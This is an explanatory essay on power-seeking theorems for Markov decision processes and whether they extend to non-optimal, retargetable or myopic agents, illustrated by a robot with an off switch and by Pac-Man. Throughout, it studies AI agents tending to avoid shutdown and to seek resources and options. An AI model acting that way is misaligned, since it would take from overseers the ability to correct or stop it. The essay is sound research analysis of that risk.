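# Do power-seeking theorems apply to agents that are not optimal and choose one step at a time?

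## What the question asks, and the ideas needed to follow it

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would have reason to want some of the same things as means to those goals, chiefly staying in operation and getting resources. Arguments that advanced AI could become dangerous without anyone giving it a dangerous goal rely heavily on this idea. The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results that formalize a version of it. The early ones assume agents that choose perfectly. Actual AI systems do not, and many pick one action at a time. The question is how much of the theorems applies to such systems.

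The informal argument is older than the theorems. In a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, held in 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (Omohundro, 2007, *The Basic AI Drives*). Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is turned off, so being turned off is a very bad result by its own standards, and it will act to prevent it. It will also try to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, because they help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the self-protection part of the argument to a single conditional.

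The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this claim the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals (things wanted for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could keep using extra resources to check that it had made 32, if doing so had no downside. Bostrom thought one could foresee that an agent would pursue such things, but not the particular actions it would take to get them.

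*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims: that certain things would help with most goals, and that agents will pursue those things. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation also covers only agents whose final goal "extends some way into the future", so it gives other agents no reason to preserve themselves.

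A theorem about power-seeking has to specify how the agent chooses. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published at NeurIPS 2021) makes the simplest assumption and models a "highly intelligent agent" as a perfect optimiser. Omohundro had already given a reason to think this harmless: a self-improving system would look for its own irrationalities and remove them unless doing so took too many resources, and so would end up close to the rational agent of economic theory. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding somewhat incoherent beliefs and saves itself the effort of fixing them. No deployed system is a perfect optimiser, so applying the theorems to real systems requires a further argument.

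### A robot with an off switch

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent acting over time.

A robot at its dock can either switch itself off permanently or drive into a corridor. From the corridor it can enter a workshop or a library, and it stays in whichever room it enters.

The dock, the corridor, the two rooms and being off are the *states*. The moves open to the robot in each state are its *actions*. The *transitions* give the probability of each next state after an action, though in this example every action has a certain outcome. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The *reward function* gives each state a number, for example 1 for every step spent off, 0 for the corridor, 3 for the workshop and 2 for the library. The theorems range over all such lists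 of numbers, including ones no engineer would write, so the example can include a reward for being off.

The last part is the *discount rate*, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later reward counts. If R₁ is the reward on the next step, R₂ the one after and so on, the agent's total is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0, only the next step counts. With γ near 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. (Economists often use the term the other way round, so that a high discount rate means a short-sighted agent.)

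A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats on total reward, for a given reward function and γ. When γ = 0.9, switching off earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Driving into the corridor and then the workshop earns nothing on the first step and 3 on every later one, which comes to 27 after discounting. The library would give 18, so the optimal policy is to drive into the corridor and then the workshop. When γ = 0.2, switching off earns 1.25 and the workshop route only 0.75, so the optimal policy is to switch off. The optimal policy changes at γ = 1/3, even though the building and the rewards stay the same.

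The *outcome* of a run is where it ends up or which states it passes through, which differs from the action taken now. "Workshop" is an outcome, while "drive into the corridor" is an action that leaves two outcomes open.

### Ways of not being optimal

People who say that real systems "aren't optimal" can mean at least three things, and the theorems fare differently under each.

The mildest departure from optimality is choosing imperfectly among outcomes. Such a robot compares the workshop, the library and being off, and usually but not always picks the best, or it compares only the outcomes it knows about. Turner and colleagues give an extreme case in an appendix, with five end states, two of which can each be reached only by taking one exact action out of 10^(10^10). An agent learning by trial and error would almost certainly never find those two. The best policy it knows picks the best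 of the other three, which may be far from optimal, but the agent is still choosing based on where it will end up. Even picking a destination at random is a way of choosing among outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) compares this to driving to a randomly chosen place, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random.

A *heuristic policy*, by contrast, consists of rules of thumb that were useful before. It has no guarantee of being optimal, and it need not compare outcomes when it acts. Suppose the workshop is on the left and the robot has learned "drive out, turn left". Right after someone swaps the rewards of the two rooms, the robot will still turn left. Thorstad recounts a real case from work by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value collecting keys as well.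 In places with plenty of keys, it gathered those and ignored the chests. This could happen with any trained system, because the *training process* (the procedure that takes a reward function and data and produces a policy) does not make the reward function the policy's goal, as Turner and Tadepalli concede in a footnote. Reward changes the network during training, but that doesn't ensure that the network will optimise reward in situations unlike the ones it trained on.

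The third thing is ignoring the future. A *myopic rule* counts only the immediate reward of the next step. At the dock it compares 1 for switching off with 0 for the corridor, and switches off. This choice is optimal when γ is 0, and is a mistake only if the 27 counts. An agent can therefore be myopic and still optimal for its own objective, while a far-sighted agent can still choose badly.

Choosing one step at a time is myopic only if the agent's scores for its actions leave out later consequences, though people often confuse the two. Every agent in a Markov decision process acts one step at a time, including optimal ones. Suppose the robot scores each action by the total reward it would collect by taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. At γ = 0.9, switching off at the dock then scores 10 and driving scores 27, and a robot that takes the higher-scoring action at every step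 ends up in the workshop. This is a standard general result. McGill University's *Lecture 10* (2026) defines an optimal policy as one that is greedy with respect to these optimal scores, meaning that it always takes the highest-scoring action available.

The foresight in the scores can also come from outside the agent. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method from Google DeepMind in which an overseer supplies it. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent on the reward for its next action plus the rewards it can expect later. MONA drops the later rewards, so the optimisation is myopic in the strict sense. But it adds an approval term to the immediate reward. This term is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects, made without waiting to see what happens, so the agent can act with as much foresight as the overseer has.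 If an overseer who knew the building added 5 points for entering the corridor, the robot would drive out at γ = 0. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also note that far-sighted behaviour can emerge from myopic training without anyone arranging it, as when a language model that has learned only to predict the next word-piece writes a coherent paragraph.

Greedy choice can go badly wrong when the scores are poor, though. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) models the reasoning of language-model agents (language models that act in a loop, using tools and reading the results before the next action) as greedy choice by a step-wise score that only approximates long-run value. It proves that such a policy can be arbitrarily far from optimal. For example, a robot that scores actions by their immediate payoff still switches itself off if the workshop's reward rises from 3 to 3,000, so its loss can grow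 without limit. The paper also proves that looking even one step ahead gives strictly better worst-case guarantees, and one extra step is enough for the robot to count the workshop's reward. These results are consistent with the textbook fact about greedy choice, which assumes the scores are correct. They show that environments with such large losses exist, but how often real agents meet them is an empirical question. Even so, the results make it hard to treat present-day language-model agents as optimal planners.

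### What "tend to" means

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) uses "tend to" in a technical sense. Optimal policies tend to take an action, in this sense, when that action is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" refers to a count of reward functions, not to how often a machine takes the action.

The robot's building is small enough to do the count by hand. Deal the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 out afresh among the corridor, the workshop, the library and the off state. There are 24 ways to do it. At γ = 0.9, driving out is optimal in 16 of them and switching off in 8. The reason is that the robot can come to rest in three places, and the off state holds the best of those three numbers a third of the time. In the technical sense, then, optimal policies in this building tend to stay on. At γ = 0 the split is 12 to 12, because all that counts is whether the corridor or the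 off state drew the larger number. (Turner and colleagues make the same remark about their own example: with γ at 0 and rewards drawn alike for every state, going left and going right are equally likely to be best.)

The count weights every arrangement equally, though the paper notes in a footnote that some may be likelier than others in practice. Its discussion returns to this point, saying that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under the theorems' conditions. Designers do provide some prior information, because they usually try to specify a good reward function, but the paper adds that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't favour bad kinds of power-seeking. The paper's Pac-Man example shows how varied the counted reward functions are. For most reward functions, not letting a ghost kill the player immediately is optimal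 for long-run average reward, and most of those functions look nothing like the game's actual score.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more everyday reading, on which an instrumentally rational agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue the thing in question. He also points out that the existing theorems assume a lot about the agent's goals (that it maximises a discounted sum of rewards, or was trained to do so) and about the situations it faces. His own version drops the discounted sum and allows any ranking of final outcomes, but it still assumes that the agent maximises perfectly, which he calls a substantive assumption.

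Turner and colleagues acknowledged the same limit, cautioning that in many real-world tasks the agent cannot observe the full state of its environment, and that "learned policies are rarely optimal", even superhuman ones when the environment is complex. They wrote that their results do not prove that hypothetical superintelligent agents will seek power. They still expected the main conclusions to generalise, noting that the field of reinforcement learning aims to bring learned policies closer to optimality. That is a reasonable hope, but their theorems do not specify how close to optimal a policy must be for them to apply. A year later, Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a condition they call retargetability, which is roughly whether changing the goal an agent starts with can redirect what it does.

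## What was proved about optimal policies

Retargetability generalises a counting argument from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The argument takes a few lines. Most of the paper is about choosing what to count, and most of the result's limits come from those choices.

### Options as time spent in places

Turner and colleagues start from an environment that has states, actions and transitions but no reward function, so that they can ask what holds across many reward functions. They describe each policy by its *visit distribution* from a given starting state, which lists how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits discounted by γ. The set of all visit distributions the agent could produce from a state represents its options there.

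The robot at its dock has three. At γ = 0.9 they are:

| Policy | Dock | Corridor | Workshop | Library | Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Go to the workshop | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the library | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 10. A policy's value under a reward function is the sum of each entry in its row times that state's reward. With the rewards used before (1 for off, 0 for the corridor, 3 for the workshop, 2 for the library) and 0 for the dock, the values are 9, 24.3 and 16.2. The ranking is the same as before, since each value is 0.9 times the earlier total (10, 27 and 18). The factor of 0.9 appears because the sum now starts at the dock, one step earlier.

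The rows depend only on the building and γ, and the goal affects only the rewards, so one can prove things about goals in general by studying the rows. Some options can be left out of the comparison. If the robot could move freely between the two rooms, it could alternate between them forever, but no reward function makes that strictly better than settling in the better room. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated.

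### POWER

The paper takes power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the total that an optimal policy would collect from state s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent collects it whatever it does next. Dividing by γ moves the start of the count forward one step. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into an average per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For the robot at the dock, this gives 24.3 / 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.7, a weighted average of 0 for one step in the corridor and 3 for every later step.

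That is the figure for one reward function. The E in the formula averages such figures over a distribution D, which represents how likely one takes each reward function to be. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Then the off state has POWER 1/2, because a robot that is off gets whatever number that state drew. The corridor has POWER 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal introduction to the theorems, extends the pattern: with n places to settle in, the figure is n/(n + 1), so it gets closer to 1 as the choices multiply. (An appendix to the paper also defines a version of POWER for agents that don't know the best policy.)

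An action seeks POWER, compared with another action, if it leads on average to a state with more POWER. Driving out therefore seeks POWER compared with switching off. The definition compares actions and doesn't classify agents as power-seeking or not. In an example from Turner's introduction, a clown steals millions of dollars from organised crime and then burns the money. Stealing the money seeks POWER, and burning it gives that POWER up. The comparison can depend on γ. Suppose one flatmate chooses tonight's ice cream shop and the other chooses where they both live next year. The first has more POWER when γ is near 0, and the second has more when γ is near 1.

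### Rearranging a goal

POWER also depends on D. If D puts all the reward on being off, no state has more POWER than the off state. Early versions of the theorems avoided this by assuming that every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. People don't write reward functions that way, and the published version drops the assumption and counts rearrangements instead.

The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions you can make from it by permuting which state gets which reward. The 24 ways of assigning 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the robot's building form an orbit if we leave out the dock, whose reward can't affect the choice. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, made by permuting the states in the same way.

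Turner and Tadepalli work through a version of Pac-Man with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. A goal gives each ending a number, and with the numbers 10, 5 and 0 there are six possible goals:

| Goal | Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| A, with death and cherry swapped | 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
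| A, with death and apple swapped | 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| B | 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| B, with death and cherry swapped | 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| B, with death and apple swapped | 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

Each goal that makes death best can be turned into two goals that make survival best, and these swaps all give different goals. So survival is best for four goals out of six. The share is two thirds in every orbit in which the three numbers differ, even if death's value in the starting goal is a million times that of fruit.

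The 2021 paper's general definition of "most" asks for less than two thirds. Let f₁ and f₂ be the two quantities to compare, for instance the probability that going right is optimal and the probability that going left is. Then f₁ is at least f₂ "for most" distributions when, for every D,

(number of members of D's orbit with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members with f₁ < f₂).

Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote among the members of the orbit. The side with more options can tie but can't lose, so at least half of every orbit gives that side at least as high a value as the other side. The paper left open whether a million suitable permutations could guarantee a bigger majority than one, and Turner and Tadepalli later proved that they can.

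The inequality must hold for every D, and D can be a single reward function known for certain, so the result does not depend on uncertainty about the agent's goals. Whether a count over permuted goals should affect what one expects of an actual agent is a separate question. Two such majority results also can't always be combined. Most distributions may give state B at least as much POWER as state A, and most may give state C at least as much as B, without most of them ranking all three in that order, because the two majorities can consist of different distributions.

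### When one set of options contains a copy of another

In larger environments one can't list the goals, so the paper uses a symmetry instead. One set of options contains a *copy* of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. Suppose only the robot's final resting place matters. Switching off allows one resting place, {off}, and driving out allows two, {workshop, library}. Swapping "off" with "workshop" turns {off} into {workshop}, so driving out contains a copy of switching off. Switching off doesn't contain a copy of driving out, because swapping states can't turn two places into one.

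The proof works for any copy. If switching off is strictly better under some reward function, swapping the rewards of the off state and the workshop makes driving out strictly better. This is because driving out is now worth at least as much as switching off was before the swap, and switching off is now worth no more than driving out was. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many members of the orbit make driving out strictly better as make switching off strictly better.

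Proposition 6.9 applies this to whole visit distributions. Suppose the options that remain after action a contain a copy of those that remain after action a′. The proposition then has two conclusions, each with its own condition:

- If the agent can't get back to its present state after a′, then for most distributions a leads to at least as much POWER as a′.
- If the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions now (or an equivalent one), then for most distributions a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal.

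Both conclusions hold at every discount rate γ from 0 to 1. If action a also opens up an option outside the copy that is uniquely best under some reward function, the reverse inequalities fail for γ strictly between 0 and 1. As an informal application, the paper suggests that optimal policies for a robot crossing a room with a vase tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it would strictly reduce the robot's options.

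The proposition covers so many discount rates because its condition is strict, and the robot's building doesn't meet it. Switching off takes one step, while both rooms lie beyond the corridor, so no relabelling turns the "switch off" row of the table into either of the others. The building would meet the condition if the robot had to pass through a powering-down state before switching off. A relabelling could then swap that state with the corridor and the off state with the workshop.

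The corridor can reverse the result. Suppose there are two corridors in a row before the rooms, and a goal gives every state a reward of 1 except for one state that gets 0. The 0 can go in any of six states. If it goes in either corridor, switching off is strictly better because the robot avoids the 0. If it goes in the off state, driving out is better. In the other three cases, the two actions tie. Switching off is therefore better for two goals in this orbit and driving out for only one, at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, even though driving out leads to more resting places.

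Thorstad overlooks this when he restates the result for the paper's main example, which has a left-hand room, a right-hand room and a shutdown state. He concludes that, at any discount rate, going left is at least as likely to be optimal as shutting down for most reward functions. But the agent reaches the shutdown state in one step and has to pass through an entrance to settle in either room, so the options on the left include no exact copy of shutting down. Turner and colleagues use a different theorem for shutdown.

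### Where the agent ends up in the long run

That theorem, 6.13, concerns *average-optimal* policies, which maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited future. The rewards in the corridors don't affect this average, because the robot passes through them once and then stays somewhere else forever. The theorem therefore uses recurrent state distributions instead of visit distributions. They record the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. The robot's building has three, one for each place where the robot can come to rest.

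The theorem compares two sets of these long-run distributions, a larger one and a smaller one. It requires that the larger set contain a copy of the smaller, and that neither set share any states with the remaining long-run distributions that some reward function makes uniquely best. If both conditions hold, then for most distributions over reward functions, an average-optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller. The building meets both conditions. With two corridors and the single 0, the actions still differ in value only when the 0 is on the off state, and then driving out is better.

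Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single 1-cycle, a state in which the agent can stay forever. If the agent can reach at least one other 1-cycle, then for most distributions an average-optimal policy is at least as likely to end up somewhere else as in the given one. If there is a third, the reverse inequality fails. The corollary is about where the agent ends up, so it doesn't rule out temporary stops, such as a robot idling in the middle of a room before moving on.

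Shutdown is usually modelled as a *terminal* state, one the agent can't leave. An agent that is going to end up elsewhere must never enter such a state, so average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. In the theorem, shutdown counts as a small set of options because it is a single state that leads only to itself. Turner's introduction has an example with eleven places where the agent can end up, one of which represents shutdown. If rewards are drawn in the same way for every state, shutdown has a 1 in 11 chance of being the best of these places, and adding more places lowers that chance. The size of the set depends on how the modeller describes shutdown, since the mathematics doesn't require one state for "off" and ten for everything else.

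In full-size Pac-Man, unlike the three-ending version, a player who survives this ghost may still die later, so some of the endings to the right are also deaths. The result still holds, because going left leads only to one "game over" screen, which shows the final position, while the other directions lead to thousands of other places to settle.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that with γ close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". The theorems don't distinguish resources from other ways of keeping options open, and the environments contain no other agents whose losses could be measured. They acknowledge that there is no formal understanding yet of when POWER-seeking policies disempower others.

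### More POWER without being optimal more often

The result does not follow from the definition of POWER, which measures how well optimal policies do from a state, because an action that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. Proposition B.1, in an appendix to the paper, gives an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but the action that leads to more POWER is optimal with probability only 1/3.

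A change to the robot's building gives the same numbers. From the dock, the robot can now go straight to the corridor or to a lobby. It can stay in the lobby for good or go on to the corridor, which leads to the workshop and the library as before. Every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and γ approaches 1. From the lobby, the robot can reach three resting places (the lobby itself and the two rooms), so the lobby's POWER is 3/4. From the corridor, it can reach two, so the corridor's POWER is 2/3.

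Going to the lobby keeps more options open, but it is optimal only if the lobby has the highest reward of the three, which is true for a third of reward functions. If the workshop or the library has the highest reward, the robot can get there by either route, but going through the lobby takes an extra step.

The two measures differ because POWER averages how much reward is available, while the probability of being optimal depends only on which action is best. A state can gain a lot of POWER from the minority of goals that require it. Turner and colleagues also prove that the "for most distributions" version of the inference fails in the same environment. The theorems therefore need their conditions on the structure of the environment, and "agents tend to go where they have more POWER" is not a safe summary of them. The two measures agree at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets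 of long-run distributions and one set contains a copy of the other. Shutdown is an obvious example of such a fork, and Turner and colleagues think these forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

### What the proof needs

All of these results assume finitely many states, an agent that can see exactly which state it is in, and rewards that depend on the state and add up over time. They also assume that the agent chooses optimally. The proof compares the best results achievable after each action, so it doesn't apply to an agent that never finds the best result or doesn't look for it.

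The symmetry has to be exact as well. Suppose the doors in the original building are unreliable, so that a robot heading for either room ends up in the other one 1% of the time. Driving out now leads at best to a 99-to-1 mixture of the two rooms, and no relabelling turns "certainly off" into a mixture, so the guarantee no longer holds for every orbit. One counterexample is the orbit of the goal that assigns 1 everywhere except for a single 0, with the robot maximising average reward. If the 0 is in either room, switching off earns 1 per step and driving out earns at most 0.99, so switching off is better for two goals in the orbit and driving out is better for only one.

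Little has changed in practice. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, driving out is still best about 66% of the time. The vote goes the other way because it counts a preference of a hundredth of a point as much as a large one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the symmetry hard to satisfy, and they list "almost similar" sets as future work.

The conclusion about shutdown also requires average reward, a restriction that *From single choice to successive choices*, a short outside summary of the results, points out. An agent with γ = 0.99 still gives some weight to the corridor. The paper proves that POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so an action that strictly seeks POWER in the limit also does so at discount rates close enough to it. It has no such result for the probability of being optimal. The two-corridor example shows why one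 would be hard to get, because the orbit favours switching off at γ = 0.999999 but driving out under average reward. For most goals, the difference between discounted and average reward matters little when γ is close to 1, but it grows as γ falls, and at γ = 0 only the next state's reward counts.

### Ngo and Turner on whether optimal agents are worth studying

AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Richard Ngo argued online about whether theorems of this kind help people understand real agents. Ngo thought they could make understanding worse. He said the optimal policy for a human would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproductive fitness. People with such brains would presumably be born knowing enormous amounts of information, and nobody would use that to predict what humans do. He argued that an optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and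 take infinite computing power to find. He thought such a policy was more like a cheat sheet than great skill, and that the two look alike only in very simple cases.

Turner first replied that people often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy. But he admitted that the proofs he had in mind cover tabular methods, which store a separate entry for every state and which nobody uses for serious tasks. Ngo answered that hardly any interesting agents come with such a guarantee. Turner also argued that it is better to start with a simplified model and then ask which differences from reality matter than to refuse to consider such models. Ngo replied that being simple doesn't make a model useful, and that some models, such as behaviourism, leave the people who study them understanding less than before.

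Turner's better argument was that one can rule out a strong agent's mistakes without being able to predict its choices. He didn't know how Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him give checkmate in two moves. Likewise, if people can see that staying on helps an agent achieve most goals, a more intelligent system can see it too, even if it is far from optimal. He agreed that it would be wrong to expect real agents to take optimal actions they couldn't find. If the laws of physics happened to give godlike power to anyone who performed some convoluted series of actions, performing it would be optimal for almost every goal, but no real agent would find the series.

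Much of the argument about shutdown lies outside the theorems. They establish that for most goals a better alternative to shutdown exists. The argument also assumes that a given agent will notice the alternative and choose by comparing where its actions lead. Ngo's other objection was to this assumption. He argued that the goals an agent learns may look very different from the space of reward functions, and that training might be good at producing rule-followers and bad at producing planners. Agents trained on almost any reward function could then do well without acquiring the instrumental goals the theorems would lead us to expect.

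Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that not listening had been a serious error which made his own work much less useful. In May 2023 he added a warning to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected to its unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training, whereas Ngo had objected to its reliance on optimality. Turner still thought one could learn something interesting from the theorems about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan.

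During the argument, he had sketched a way to handle policies that may not be optimal. His idea was to consider any algorithm that takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy, good or bad, and to study what its policies tend to do as the reward function varies.

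## How retargetability replaces optimality in the proof

The proof about optimal policies relies on swapping the values of two outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli point out that agents who don't pick the best option can react to the swap in the same way. For instance, a Pac-Man who always picks the *worst* option switches from dying to eating the cherry when a swap gives the cherry death's low value. The counting argument requires only that the agent's choice change when the values are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli call this property retargetability and redo the proof with it in place of optimality.

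### Simple and n-fold retargetability

A decision rule here is a function that takes a parameter θ and gives the probability p(A | θ) that the agent ends up with an outcome in the set A. In the three-ending version of Pac-Man, A contains only death, and B contains the cherry and the apple. A parameter "favours" B if it makes B more likely than A. Usually θ is a list of utilities, one per outcome, but it can be anything that can be permuted. One of the paper's examples is a rule that takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and picks death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise.

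A rule is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. If Pac-Man maximises utility, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry does this. The counting argument from the 2021 paper then gives the same bare majority for B, without assuming that the agent chooses optimally.

A bigger majority takes several permutations. A rule is *n-fold retargetable* from A to B if one can choose n permutations for each orbit that meet these conditions:

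- Each permutation turns every parameter in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B.
- The results are parameters that the rule allows.
- Two different permutations never produce the same result, even when one applies them to different A-favouring parameters.

The condition about allowed parameters matters when a designer limits the goals in advance. If the designer allows only goals that rank death first, swapping death with the cherry gives a goal outside the allowed set, so we can't count it.

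### The counting proof

Theorem 3.6 states that if a rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit

(number of parameters with p(B | θ) > p(A | θ)) ≥ n × (number with p(B | θ) < p(A | θ)).

To prove it, suppose exactly 10 parameters in an orbit favour A. The first permutation turns them into 10 parameters that favour B, which are all distinct because a permutation can be undone. Each further permutation gives 10 more, none of which can repeat an earlier one. After n permutations, the orbit is therefore known to contain at least 10n distinct parameters that favour B, all of them allowed.

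An example in the paper's appendix shows what goes wrong if results can repeat. Let θ be an ordering of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and let the rule favour death for 132, 213 and 321 and fruit for 123, 231 and 312. Swapping the first two numbers turns every ordering that favours death into one that favours fruit, and so does swapping the first and last. The split is still three to three, not two to one in favour of fruit, because both swaps produce the same three fruit orderings. For example, 312 comes from 132 by the first swap and from 213 by the second.

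The number rule from before does not have this problem. Only 1 leads to death, and swapping 1 with each of the other five numbers gives five different results, so the rule is five-fold retargetable. A rule that picked death for every number from 1 to 5 and survival for 6 would have the same endings available but would not be retargetable towards survival. So having more ways to survive than to die guarantees nothing unless we also know how the rule uses its parameter.

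The theorem also gives a minimum share of each orbit. If the number of parameters favouring A is a and the number favouring B is b, then b is at least n × a, so a + b is at least (n + 1) × a. Parameters favouring A therefore make up at most 1/(n + 1) of the orbit. The rest, at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit, make B at least as likely as A. That is two thirds for n = 2 and 99.8% for n = 500. For optimal policies, Turner and Tadepalli's result settles the question about bigger majorities that the 2021 paper left open. If the larger set contains 500 copies of the smaller one, it is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

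The bound can sound stronger than it is because "at least as likely" includes ties. Suppose Pac-Man tosses a fair coin to decide between dying and surviving, whatever his goal. No parameter favours death, so the rule counts as n-fold retargetable for every n. Every parameter in the orbit makes survival at least as likely as death, yet he dies half the time. A and B also don't have to cover every possible outcome, so a parameter can "favour" B by giving it a 2% chance and A a 1% chance.

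### Seven ways of choosing

Theorem 3.6 assumes retargetability, so Turner and Tadepalli still have to show that particular rules have it. To do this, they describe the agent's options as *outcome lotteries*, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. A guaranteed cherry is a lottery with probability 1 on the cherry. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The visit distributions used in the proof about optimal policies are also outcome lotteries, so the new results cover Markov decision processes too.

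Proposition A.11 covers seven rules for choosing from a menu of lotteries. It assumes that B contains n copies of A, in the earlier sense that swapping outcomes turns A into part of B. Each swap must leave the other copies and the menu as a whole unchanged. The Pac-Man menu meets these requirements with n = 2, because swapping death with either fruit doesn't affect the other fruit and keeps the same three options.

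Two of the seven rules are versions of maximising that differ in how they treat ties. A third picks the option with the lowest expected utility, which is the same as maximising after reversing the sign of every utility.

*Boltzmann* choice makes better options more likely without ruling out worse ones. The agent picks an option with expected utility u with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where T is the "temperature". It nearly always picks the best option when T is low, and picks almost at random when T is very high.

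The *best-of-k* rule draws k options at random from the menu, with repeats allowed, and picks the best. With k = 1 the choice is random, and as k grows the rule approaches maximising.

A *satisficer* sets a threshold and chooses at random among all the options that reach it. The idea of settling for a good enough option comes from the economist Herbert Simon.

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to a maximiser, ranks the options and draws at random from the top fraction q. It uses a base distribution, which sets how likely each option is before the ranking. The proposition covers only a uniform base distribution, where every option is equally likely, and Turner and Tadepalli conjecture the result for certain others.

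The results for the first six rules also hold for uncertain goals, meaning probability distributions over utilities. For quantilizers, Turner and Tadepalli prove the result only for a single known list of utilities.

### Six goals under different rules

Six Pac-Man goals assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings. None of these rules distinguishes the two fruits except by utility, so the probability of death depends only on which utility death has. Death has each utility in two of the six goals.

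| Rule | Chance of death if death is worth 10 | If worth 5 | If worth 0 | Goals favouring survival | Ties | Goals favouring death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimise | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Best of two draws | 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisfice, threshold 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
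| Quantilize, top 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pick an ending at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for two draws come from nine equally likely pairs. If death is worth 10, Pac-Man dies in the five pairs that contain death. If death is worth 5, he dies in the three pairs that contain death but not the better fruit. If death is worth 0, he dies only in the one pair where both draws are death.

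Boltzmann choice at T = 1 is close to maximising, but the number of goals that make survival more likely than death changes as the temperature rises. Above about T = 10.4, all six do, because the two fruits together are more likely than death even when death has the highest utility.

A satisficer with a threshold of 3 accepts a utility of either 10 or 5. If death has one of those utilities, death and one fruit qualify, and Pac-Man picks each half the time. If death is worth 0, only the two fruits qualify, so he survives. Two goals therefore favour survival, four tie and none favours death. The theorem's inequality holds, since 2 is at least 2 × 0. According to the commentary on Turner and Tadepalli's version of this table, two thirds of the permutations strictly favour survival under every rule shown, but the correct share for this satisficer is one third. Turner and Tadepalli shade the four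 ties differently in the table, so the mistake is in the commentary and doesn't affect the proof.

The counts depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 6, only the best option is good enough, so the satisficer acts as a maximiser and the split is four to two. With a threshold of 0, every option is good enough, and he has a two-thirds chance of surviving under each of the six goals.

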